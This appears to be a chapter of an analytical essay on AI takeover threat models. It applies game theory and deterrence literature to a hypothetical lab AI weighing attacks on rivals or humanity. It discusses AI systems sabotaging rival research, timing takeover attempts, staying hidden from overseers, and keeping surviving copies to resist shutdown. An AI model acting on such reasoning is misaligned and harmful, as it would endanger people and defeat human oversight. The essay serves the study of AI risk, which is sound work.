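5. Hypothetical enemies include AIs that somebody might build later, and even alien AIs in space.

Turchin and Denkenberger think that stopping other teams would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because an AI may be much harder to fight than a government. Stopping them would also be easier for the laboratory's system, since erasing a hard drive takes far less power than disarming a state. A system that acted against the fifth kind of opponent, rivals that are merely possible, would never finish, because it could always imagine another.

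The twelve might be the new system's allies at first. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that turns on its owners early makes more enemies than one that works with them, and that it won't have the owners' help if its self-improvement gets stuck.

They call the result a drive to militarise. The term covers any means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation, and the strategic posture that goes with such means. A tool for breaking into a rival's computers would count.

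Turchin and Denkenberger claim that even a benevolent system would face this pressure, because it could protect people from other AIs only if it could reach everyone. If its success were in doubt, it might decide to sacrifice some lives. Suppose it calculated that an attack on a rival would kill a million people but raise the chance of saving all eight billion by one percentage point. That increase equals 80 million expected lives saved, so a system that counted only expected lives would attack. The result depends on the one-point estimate, which a young system would have to guess. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this reasoning to that of communists who accepted millions of victims for the sake of a future society that never came.

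Two benevolent systems could also end up in conflict. If they knew they had the same goals, one could switch itself off, and if their goals were merely compatible, they could merge. But each might suspect the other of lying about its goals, and a system could fake the source code it offered as proof. In that case, Turchin and Denkenberger expect both to arm themselves. Because both care about people, each could then threaten to harm people unless the other gave way.

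Their claim goes too far when they extend it to every kind of mind. They argue that even a system that does not maximise anything must adopt military goals for a time or lose the struggle for the world. This assumes that somebody else has already started that struggle. A system that wanted little could live among similar systems, as most companies live among competitors without arming against them.

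### Would it be cheaper to remove humanity?

Destroying every rival project would not stop people from starting new ones. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023), who helped to build the resource model, considers a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people. It might kill them by using the energy of the Sun or of living things, but he thinks it would also have another reason to kill them. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second could be a match for the first even if people alone were not. To Soares, killing them looked easier than protecting everything the AI built against whatever they produced next, or than monitoring them all while they tried to evade it.

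Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth fit for people might delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year, so it would lose very little in the long run. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans.

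A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Humanity would spend far more than that on many things it cares about only slightly, such as respecting gods most people don't believe in. If sparing people costs that little, even a slight concern for them could decide whether a system lets them live, but so could a slight wish to see them dead.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, answered the point about monitoring. He estimated that running several superintelligent AI police for every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. The police would only need more copies of the security systems that an AI society would already have everywhere.

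Soares answered that his post was about an AI that did not care at all. He thinks that making a very capable AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring after it reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it would build an improved imitation rather than keep the originals. Christiano knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all. They disagree mostly about what AI systems will value, since on either view sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources.

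A superintelligence would also not need to kill everyone to stop humanity from building AI. One commenter suggested that it could destroy all technological infrastructure, because eight billion people living as humans did 200,000 years ago could not build a rival soon. The commenter admitted that most of them might die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains.

Christiano thought people were more likely to die if powerful AIs were in conflict with each other. Expanding a few days sooner adds almost nothing to what a whole society can eventually obtain, but it can give one competitor a much larger share. An AI at war with an equal might therefore seize resources that people needed, even if it would have spared those people in peacetime. A weak AI might also kill many people because it could not control them any other way, or because it had to carry out a threat. Christiano put the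 chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover closer to 50 per cent than 99. Soares doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage more easily.

The reassuring part of this exchange applies to a mature superintelligence, and the laboratory's system would be nowhere near that stage. A trillionth of what 64 chips can do in a year is about two thousandths of a second on one chip, which is too little to police anybody. The system could not kill humanity either, and it would need people to make chips and supply electricity. But it might be able to sabotage the few groups working on something close to its own method. Of the points in the exchange, Christiano's warning about weak AIs and near-equals therefore fits the scenario best.

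### The successor as a rival

Another commenter on Soares's post observed that a superintelligence can build the next superintelligence better than people can, so it may have more to fear from its own successors. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib developed this into an argument against the usual picture of recursive self-improvement. He argued that an improved AI endangers the original for the same reasons that a superintelligence endangers people. He treats words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

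In Salib's main example, an AI gets a reward during training for making paperclips. Most of its early rewards come from bending metal, so it learns to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a stronger successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The two systems now have conflicting uses for the same metal, so the stronger one has a reason to get rid of the weaker.

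Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but differs from it. They have observed it in small systems. In one experiment, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting keys it could not use.

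Exact copies would avoid retraining but might still compete with the original. If a system's goal is to maximise the metal it bends itself, a copy with the same goal would compete with it for metal. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Faster hardware would be a safer improvement for the system, though he suspects running much faster could change its priorities too. Getting that hardware might also require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice.

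Whether a system stops improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor (giving it the same goals). Salib thinks seeing the danger is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument, while only a few can improve the best AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs could decide. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs could keep improving without a pause, but people would probably solve alignment as well.

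Developments in 2026 show no such pause. AI agents helped to build another AI by writing nearly all the code for Mirendil's language model. But they were following a researcher's instructions, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a system would act if it had lasting goals of its own and saw a successor as a threat to them.

If Salib is right, the laboratory's system might stay at the level it reached after a month. Its lead would then stop growing, and a rival could catch up. Caution about self-improvement would not prevent the original jump, though, because the twelve produce that jump by training the system. They could also train a stronger version whether or not the current one agreed.

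The danger from successors would give the system another reason to interfere with people. Salib suggests that AIs might hold back human research by corrupting data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. They would do this to prevent a dangerous superintelligence, and because they would expect people to stop running old models once better ones existed. So a system that refuses to improve itself because it fears its successor may still sabotage a university group's research for much the same reason.

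A rival could also push the system into taking the risk. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything to a rival if it stays as it is. Building a successor cuts this to 5 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the successor has other goals. The total risk from building it is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

which is less than 0.30, so the system builds it. If the danger from rivals were only 10 per cent to begin with, it would do better to stay as it is. Salib recognises this arms-race problem, but he thinks AIs might find it easier than people do to agree on restraint, partly because there would be few of them at first.

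### Useful does not mean pursued

The argument so far infers what a system would do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to that inference. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first does not establish the second, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The third claim is much stronger than the second, since most people who want a salary do not want to rule the world.

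Supporters have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021, which compares situations by the number of futures an agent can still reach from them. In a simplified case, a system can shut down, prove theorems or design proteins. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these outcomes. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, so the system prefers to stay on in the other four. The theorem generalises this result to show that, under most rearrangements of an agent's values, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer.

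Thorstad replies that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose shutdown is replaced with a network of ten harmless states, such as counting different flocks of sheep, which the system can never leave. There are now twelve outcomes, and the best one lies inside the network in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most systems would choose to count sheep for ever. That would give designers an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible system would treat all ten states as much the same, counting outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do.

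Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows how likely the agent was to have them, because training does not assign values at random. Most possible ways of treating an old lady at a road crossing are crimes, but that does not mean a person who helps her across became kind by luck. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

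These are good objections to treating power-seeking as a near certainty. Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how it would act while pursuing a goal over months. The laboratory's system would also not be a language model.

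His criticism also applies less strongly to the scenario than to claims about world domination. The laboratory's system would threaten others if it wrecked a few training runs, which takes much less ambition than disempowering humanity. But the system would still have to care little enough about its victims, or about the rules it would be breaking, to do this.

### Goals that give no reason to attack

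Some goals would give a system little reason to see a rival as a threat, even if it pursued them single-mindedly. But each of these goals has a weakness that could give the system such a reason.

| Goal | Why a rival matters little | What could bring the threat back |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded: make 32 paperclips | The system can finish before a rival interferes | It keeps checking its work and wants resources for more checks |
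| Short-lived: answer tonight's question | It does not care what a rival does next month | A rival could interfere tonight |
| Indifferent to who succeeds: get a disease cured | A second system would help | It does not trust the second system to share the goal |
| Frugal: use as few resources as possible | It has no wish to grow | A rival might force it to use more |

People easily overestimate the safety of a bounded goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom points out that a system could always run one more test to check that it had made 32. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but the system would keep testing unless it had something better to do or testing had a drawback that mattered to its goal. A safe version therefore needs a limit on effort as well as on paperclips. Limiting the goal to a small place has a similar problem, because a system whose goal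 concerns only one building may still try to acquire the rest of the world's resources to guard it.

A system that doesn't care who achieves its goals can yield to another system instead of competing with it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker destroys itself so that the stronger can take control. This requires a great deal of trust. According to Self-Aware Systems, a system would usually want to preserve itself even among its own copies, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment.

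The twelve know which tasks they used to train their system. If every task ended within an hour, that would be some evidence, though not proof, that its goals are short-lived. The researchers in the experiment with the chests also knew exactly what they had rewarded, and their agent still learned to collect keys.

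## Strike now or wait: the timing problem

A system that regards possible rivals as a threat still has to decide when to act. The laboratory's system would probably do better against people the longer it waited, since it could earn money, rent more chips and correct its own faults as long as nobody noticed. But waiting might weaken its position against other AI systems, because each month gives another group a chance to build one as strong or stronger. People will probably stop the system if it attacks early, but if it waits, it may defeat them and then lose to another AI.

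### A growing chance and a growing crowd

A simple model from online discussions of AI risk puts both effects into one fraction:

chance of final success = P(t) ÷ N(t)

P(t) is the chance that the system could overpower humanity if it attacked after t years. N(t) is the effective number of AI systems, including this one, that would then fight over what was left. In the model, each has an equal chance of winning that fight. "Effective" means the count is adjusted for strength, so a weak rival adds less than one. How fast N grows depends on how many groups are close behind and on the lead time.

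Suppose P starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold a year. P reaches 100 per cent after about 6.6 years, when N is 1.5^6.6, or about 15. Waiting until then raises the system's chance of final success, P/N, from 1 per cent to just under 7 per cent. The system should then attack at once, because P cannot rise any further and rivals keep arriving.

If the two growth rates change places, the chance of success shrinks by a quarter every year (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75).

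| Years waited | Success if P doubles and N grows 1.5-fold | Success if P grows 1.5-fold and N doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In the second case the system should attack immediately, even if P starts at one in a million, because its chance will never be better than on the first day. The model therefore implies that the systems slowest to gain power are the most reckless. If most AI systems were like this, a series of hopeless attacks would warn people long before a competent system was ready.

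Quick plans also do better than reliable ones in this model. Suppose the system in the first case has a second plan, whose chance against humanity can never exceed 50 per cent but reaches that level in three years. N is then about 3.4, so the plan's overall chance of success is 0.5 ÷ 3.4, or roughly 15 per cent. That is twice the overall chance of the first plan, which cannot fail against humanity.

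Waiting helps as long as P grows by a larger percentage than N. Rivals therefore matter much less if the system's ability jumps suddenly. If P doubled every week for the laboratory's system while N still grew 1.5-fold a year, the system would be ready to attack in under seven weeks, with a 95 per cent chance of final success. But a system on 64 chips may soon reach a limit. If P could never exceed 2 per cent, the system in the first case would do best to attack after one year, with a 1.3 per cent chance of final success.

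A single rival gives the system less reason to hurry than a growing number of rivals would. One equal rival halves the system's chance, but if the system's P is still doubling every year, it makes up that loss in a year.

### Other deadlines

The system could lose its opportunity even if no rival appeared. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI whose developers are still training it. Further training might change its goal, or the developers might drop the model because they had a better one or their board had dismissed the chief executive. The essay suggests that the AI would compare how fast its goal was decaying with how fast its odds of success were improving, and that this comparison would imply a best time to act.

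Suppose we add to the fraction a 30 per cent chance each year that the twelve will delete the system or retrain it with a different goal. In the first case above, each year of waiting now multiplies the system's prospects by 2 × 0.7 ÷ 1.5, or 0.93. A system that would have waited more than six years because of its rivals should now attack on the first day.

Thirty per cent a year may even be too low for twelve researchers who are still changing their method. But the calculation counts any change of goal as a total loss. The essay points out that the AI might accept a small change, and that it might find a way to protect its goal during training. If it could protect its goal before it was able to attack, training would no longer give it a reason to hurry.

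A capable system could also change the growth rates, which are fixed in the model. Take the second case, in which rivals multiply faster than the system gains power. Suppose that after three years it sabotages other projects, so that N grows only 1.2-fold a year from then on, but exposes itself and halves its P. Its chance of success drops to 0.2 per cent, then climbs to 2 per cent about ten years later, twice the chance of an immediate attack. If the sabotage took effect only after six years, the chance would never exceed 0.6 per cent, even if the sabotage didn't reduce P. So a system in this position should either attack at once or slow its rivals early. A public scare about AI would also slow them, so the system might benefit from somebody else's failed attack.

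### Survival without victory

The fraction depends on the assumptions that every AI is the enemy of every other and that anything short of final victory is worth nothing. Both might hold for a system that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips, since it could not share the universe with one that wanted to turn it into something else, but they might not hold for other systems.

Rivals could combine instead of fighting. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) describes an imagined race in which two misaligned systems merge their interests, and one of them later considers a settlement with people. These events are at least as plausible as an immediate war of all against all, though the story is not evidence that real systems would behave this way. If two of ten rivals merged, N would fall. The remaining systems might also join forces with people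 against whichever AI was closest to winning. P would then fall as N rose, and the leader would be worse off than the model suggests.

The assumption about survival makes a bigger difference. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses AI systems that have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control and expect more capable successors to replace them. Such a system might still care about its own well-being or a cause such as animal welfare, or it might want only a limited number of paperclips. Any of these systems would value some outcomes in which it didn't gain control.

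Suppose the laboratory's system values victory at 100 and a quiet existence, in which it gets a little of what it wants, at 5. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success is worth 1. If the system thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being left alone, waiting is worth 2.5, so it waits. This reverses the model's conclusion about weak systems, because the worse a system's odds are, the less it gives up by not attacking. A weak system would be reckless only if it cared about nothing except victory, or if it expected people to delete it whatever it did.

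A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* made the related objection that seizing power and waiting are not the only options, and that an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably look first for safer ways to get what it wants. The author agreed, adding that takeover is much less interesting to an AI that is unlikely to succeed.

### A prisoner's dilemma by one point

So far N has stood for many systems. When there are only two, each also has to consider what the other is about to do. The same discussions of AI risk include a table for this case. Each cell gives a system's own percentage chance of final victory, followed by its rival's.

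| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| **Attack** | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

If both AIs wait, they grow strong enough to be sure of defeating humanity, and each then has an even chance of beating the other. If both attack early, they weaken themselves, and humanity will probably defeat them both.

Attacking is better whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, attacking gives 51 instead of 50, and if the rival attacks, attacking gives 20 instead of 10. Both systems therefore attack and get 20 each, although both would have had 50 if they had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

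The dilemma depends on a single point. If a lone attacker's chance is 49 instead of 51, a system that expects its rival to wait should wait as well. Mutual waiting is then stable, but only if each side has enough confidence in the other. Let q be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting is better if

50q + 10(1 − q) > 49q + 20(1 − q)

which holds when q is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A system that gives its rival a 10 per cent chance of attacking should attack first, even though both prefer peace and neither would gain anything by attacking a rival that was sure to wait.

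The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot. Either man may then shoot first because he fears the other will shoot in self-defence.

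Schelling's condition for restraint compares two mistakes. If p is the chance that the other side attacks, a player should hold back as long as

p ÷ (1 − p) < cost of attacking by mistake ÷ cost of failing to attack by mistake

In the altered table, attacking a rival that would have waited loses one point (50 − 49), and waiting for a rival that attacks loses ten (20 − 10). The limit on p is therefore 1/11, which is equivalent to the 91 per cent threshold because 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91.

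Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this limit the "critical risk". He used it to judge weapons by their effect on the other side's fear as well as by the damage they could do. Small changes to the table move it a long way:

| Lone attacker's chance | Victim's chance | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | None: attacking always pays |
| 49 | 10 | 9% |
| 40 | 10 | 50% |
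| 49 | 19 | 50% |
| 40 | 19 | 91% |

The situation is safest when surprise helps the attacker little and harms the victim little. Ellsberg's example of a bad purchase was slow, unprotected missiles in Europe. They would add almost nothing to American retaliation, because a Soviet attack would destroy them first, but they would make an American first strike more effective. The Soviet Union would therefore need less evidence of a coming attack before it preferred to strike. A tool for breaking into a rival's computers would create the same danger if the rival could easily destroy it first.

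An attack driven by this kind of fear is pre-emptive, whereas the attacks in the P/N model are preventive. The laboratory's system might have reason for only one of these. A rival that had never heard of the laboratory could not be about to attack it in self-defence, so reciprocal fear would begin only once each system suspected the other existed.

### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling tried to construct a case in which such fears build on each other until one of two calculating players attacks. He failed at first, even though it seems obvious that each side's alarm should add to the other's.

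He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally, whether through madness, error or a misunderstanding of its interests. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that peace is still the better choice, so neither attacks deliberately. If the chance is above 50 per cent for either player, both attack. Worrying about what the other side thinks therefore either adds nothing to the original danger or makes an attack certain.

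Fear multiplies if the players are nervous. When an armed householder confronts an armed burglar and the householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and becomes more likely to fire, which frightens the householder further. Schelling found that warning systems can produce a similar effect even when the players are calm. A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A side that fears attack more will accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its opponent has reason to make its own warning system more sensitive too.

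This second mechanism applies directly to AI systems that watch for intruders. The laboratory's system would have to distinguish a hostile probe by a rival from ordinary criminal hacking, a security test or a fault in its own software. The more it feared a rival, the less evidence it would require. Unlike Schelling's calculating players, it would also lack an accurate figure for the other's chance of attacking.

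One remedy Schelling suggests is for a rich country to pay to improve its enemy's warning system, because an enemy that can tell bombers from seagulls is less likely to attack by mistake. He compares this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Two AI systems could also gain from reliable evidence about each other's activities, but a system that depended on secrecy would have to give up some of it to supply that evidence.

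### Von Neumann's advice

Some people argue that the same logic makes war between humanity and a strong AI unavoidable. People cannot be certain that the AI is safe, so they have a reason to destroy it to protect themselves. The AI can work this out, which gives it a reason to destroy them first. Each side can wait or strike, and whoever strikes first removes the other. They conclude that striking first is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

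Critics replied that the argument would also have justified a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, recommended such an attack before the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, because he thought the arsenal would make war inevitable. He said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the next day, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock. The United States did not follow his advice, and the nuclear war he expected has not happened.

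The critics' explanation was that von Neumann had modeled the wrong game. Once each side was able and committed to retaliate, whoever struck first would suffer terrible damage in return. They added that people who know some game theory often stop looking after they find one horrifying equilibrium, even though the game may have others and the players can sometimes change its rules. The proponent of the AI argument conceded that he had not shown that a first strike was the only equilibrium. He still thought that people would need to build an equivalent of mutual destruction into their relations with a strong AI, and that this would be much harder than it was between states.

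However, the threat of retaliation cannot explain all of the years without a nuclear war. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, dates both sides' secure ability to retaliate only from 1968. It puts the United States well ahead in 1945–1952 and 1962–1967, when it could have disarmed the Soviet Union in a first strike. During those years the United States had the opportunity that von Neumann wanted it to use.

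Some officials in Washington also raised the idea of preventive war. Time's *Background For War* (1950) reported that the Secretary of the Navy had suggested considering a "war of aggression for peace" and that the Air Force had suspended a major general for a similar proposal. President Truman discouraged official discussion of preventive war. Time concluded that starting one in 1950 would be a tragic blunder, largely because of the Red Army rather than Soviet bombs. If the United States destroyed Soviet industry, the Red Army could occupy Western Europe and set up new centres of power there. The Americans would then have to bomb their allies' cities, invade the continent or leave it to the Communists.

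A weaker side can deter an attack by holding something the attacker values, even if it cannot strike back at the attacker's homeland. Public opinion and leaders' own scruples can also prevent an attack that looks profitable in a table, but a misaligned AI might have no such scruples. One case in which war did not follow is weak evidence about how likely war was, since the same policies might have led to war.

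### A second strike from a few machines

Schelling considers a balance stable if neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Being able to destroy each other is not enough. In a Western gunfight, either man can kill the other, so both hurry to draw.

Second-strike ability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that it was much harder to achieve than most commentators believed. One of them had written that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack. He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, which make a useful checklist for the laboratory's system.

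| Hurdle | For a system on 64 rented chips |
|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents | Spare copies cost money, and any of them might give the system away or act on a false alarm |
| Survive the attack | The chips may all be in one building, under one contract |
| Decide to retaliate and pass on the decision | A surviving copy must learn that an attack has happened and who carried it out |
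| Reach the enemy | The rival may be unknown or cut off from outside networks |
| Get through active defences | The rival will expect retaliation |
| Do damage despite passive protection | The rival may have spare copies too |

The system fails the second hurdle as long as it exists only in the laboratory, because somebody could end it by switching off the power. But unlike a bomber force, software can survive anywhere a copy exists. In the AI Futures Project's story, a system survives a shutdown order because other people in many places are running it.

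How much such copies would help depends on what hardware the system needs. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming chip would be enough, a copy could run on a great many machines. If the system needs a large share of the 64 chips, as Kimi K3 would, a stored copy could not run until somebody provided the hardware.

A surviving copy also gives the system less reason to attack out of fear. If survival raises the victim's chance in the two-player table from 10 to 19, for example, the system's critical risk rises from 9 per cent to 50. But survival alone does not discourage a rival that would gain from destroying the laboratory. That takes a second strike, which means the copies must be able to do harm and the rival must know about them. The laboratory's system would therefore have to reveal that it exists before it could make a credible threat.

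Humanity has almost all the second-strike ability, meaning the ability to retaliate after being attacked. People lived without computers for most of history and could do so again, though with enormous hardship, whereas the system depends on chips and electricity that people supply. An attack by a system running on 64 chips would leave governments able to respond, which gives the system a strong reason to wait. But because it could barely retaliate, nothing would deter people from switching it off if they found it. It therefore has a reason to stay hidden and, if it expects to be found, a reason to attack soon.

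### A system that overrates its chances

All these calculations use the real odds, but the system would act on its own estimates. In the two-player table, a system that puts a lone attacker's chance at 51 percent when it is really 49 percent will attack even if it is sure its rival would wait.

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, argues that errors like this decide which system attacks first. It is named after a video-game player who charges at the monsters before his team is ready. Suppose 1,000 hostile AI systems each estimate how long they need to prepare before they can defeat humanity. The correct answer is ten years, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. Most of the systems would be roughly ready when they attacked, but the one with the most optimistic estimate attacks first. In titotal's simulations, the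 first attack typically came after about 3.8 years.

With ten systems, the first attack typically came after 7.5 years, which is still too early. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, each system has an even chance of attacking too soon. The chance that none does is one in eight for three systems and one in 1,024 for ten.

In a second simulation, developers released systems one after another over five years. The time a system needed to prepare a successful attack fell from ten years to one, and the systems estimated that time more accurately. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that needed another 7.6 years, and the better systems arrived too late to prevent it. titotal could make the first attack succeed by assuming that the earliest systems needed a century, so that even their optimistic estimates left time for better systems to overtake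 them.

titotal concludes that failed attacks would probably warn people, who would then restrict AI severely. This reaches the same result as the P/N model by a different route. There, weak systems attack because they know their odds are poor and getting worse, while here they attack because they wrongly think their odds are good. The second reason seems more robust, since it does not require a system to prefer a hopeless attack to a quiet existence.

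One reason to expect mistakes of this kind is that a system cannot rehearse a war against humanity, though it can check a proof or run a program thousands of times. titotal notes that much of what it would need to know can be learned only through large experiments, which would risk exposing it. A system that passed expert level within a month might have excellent judgement in fields that give quick feedback and still be badly wrong about how governments would respond to an attack.

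Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how well AI systems would time an attack. One expected early systems to vary, with some attacking too soon and others waiting too long. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of taking over would behave quite rationally, because it would need good judgement to have such a chance at all. The first replied that a system might be good at modelling the world but still make poor decisions about its own values and future versions. If the second reader is right, overconfidence mostly affects systems with little chance of winning, whose attacks are useful as warnings because they are likely to fail.

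However, failed attacks can still do harm, and enough attempts could eventually produce a success. If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and defences do not improve, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of fifty will succeed. A few weak attacks might also persuade people that AI is easy to defeat, which titotal accepts is a danger when there are only a few hostile systems.

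The argument applies poorly to the laboratory's system. titotal's result comes from choosing the most optimistic of many estimates, but here there may be only one system, and its single estimate could as easily be right or too cautious as too optimistic. titotal also accepts that the reasoning fails if an AI goes from harmless to overwhelming too quickly for weaker systems to attack first. Earlier failures by other companies' systems could still have put people on guard, but people would learn nothing from them about a laboratory with a different method. If the laboratory's own system attacked too soon and failed, the twelve might be the first to find out, and they would have their own reasons for not telling anyone.

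## When a bargain is better than an attack

Instead of attacking or waiting, the laboratory's system could offer something in exchange for safety. Whether that would work depends on how damaging a fight would be and whether each side would keep its promises.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and risky. He showed that, under very broad conditions, there is some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting.

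### Why fighting wastes the prize

Suppose the laboratory's system and an equally strong rival both want the same 100 chips. Each would have an even chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy 20 chips. Each side therefore expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 chips from fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40.

The range of splits that both sides would accept over a fight is equal to the damage the fight would cause, which is 20 chips here. This is true even if one side is more likely to win. If the laboratory's system had only a 30 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 24 chips from a fight and its rival would expect 56. They could then agree to give the system anywhere from 24 to 44 chips.

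Conflicting goals are therefore not enough to explain a war. Fearon found essentially two explanations for war between rational states. The states may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both would prefer. A dispute over a prize that nobody can divide is also a commitment problem. The sides could toss a coin for it without destroying anything, but the loser might fight anyway.

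In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He thinks misjudged strength and shifting power are especially likely causes of such a war. He also expects the two sides to lack shared limits on how they fight.

### Misjudged strength

If both sides in the example put their own chance of winning at 65 per cent, each expects 52 chips from a fight. Together they want 104, which is more than there are to divide. At 60 per cent each, they would want 96, and a bargain would be possible. Because a fight does damage, both sides can be a little overconfident, but not much, and still find a division they prefer to fighting.

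Goldstein gives several reasons to expect larger errors. An AI's test score can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. There has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from, and some weapons that kill people don't damage software. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly outside the conditions they were trained in. People may be overconfident too, if they assume that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool. A side that is certain of winning expects to get all 80 surviving chips, so it will offer at most 20. Its opponent will accept that only if it thinks its own chance of winning is 25 per cent or less.

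Secrecy makes this worse, because a government that has never heard of the laboratory has no estimate of the system's strength. The government would have to start from the system's own claims, and a weak system has reason to exaggerate. The system may also lose an advantage by demonstrating it. If it breaks into a network to show that it can, the network's owner will repair the flaw. If it shows how many chips it runs on, it helps people find them. It could safely publish a proof of a famous theorem, but that would be poor evidence of its ability to survive an attack.

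A sudden jump in capability adds to the problem because last week's test would have measured a weaker system. Goldstein recommends better measurement, war games and research into how AI systems reach their decisions, but all of these require access to the system before a dispute begins.

### Fights without shared limits

Even countries at war often observe limits they never negotiated. Goldstein explains this using Schelling's idea of focal points, the obvious places to stop. For example, if several people will win a prize for all naming the same positive number, they tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can serve as a focal point.

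In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3, and its victim gets nothing. If q is the chance that the other side shows restraint, restraint is the better choice when

0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q)

which means when q is above one half. Precedent gives human enemies some of that confidence, and so does symmetry, since each side has cities and civilians that the other could harm in return. An AI may have neither.

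The two sides' limits could be badly mismatched in the laboratory's case. Its chips are housed among other customers' machines, so a bomb would hit people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The rental company could instead end the contract, which people would regard as a trivial measure but which would be total defeat for a system with no copies elsewhere.

When a strong AI emerges suddenly and in secret, there is no time for customs to develop. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

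The lack of limits is mainly a reason to expect a more destructive war, but it may also make war less likely. In Fearon's model, the more destructive a war would be, the more agreements both sides would prefer to fighting, provided they both foresee the damage.

### When one side will be stronger later

A rising power can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it will have less reason to keep the promise. This gives the declining power a motive for preventive war. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example.

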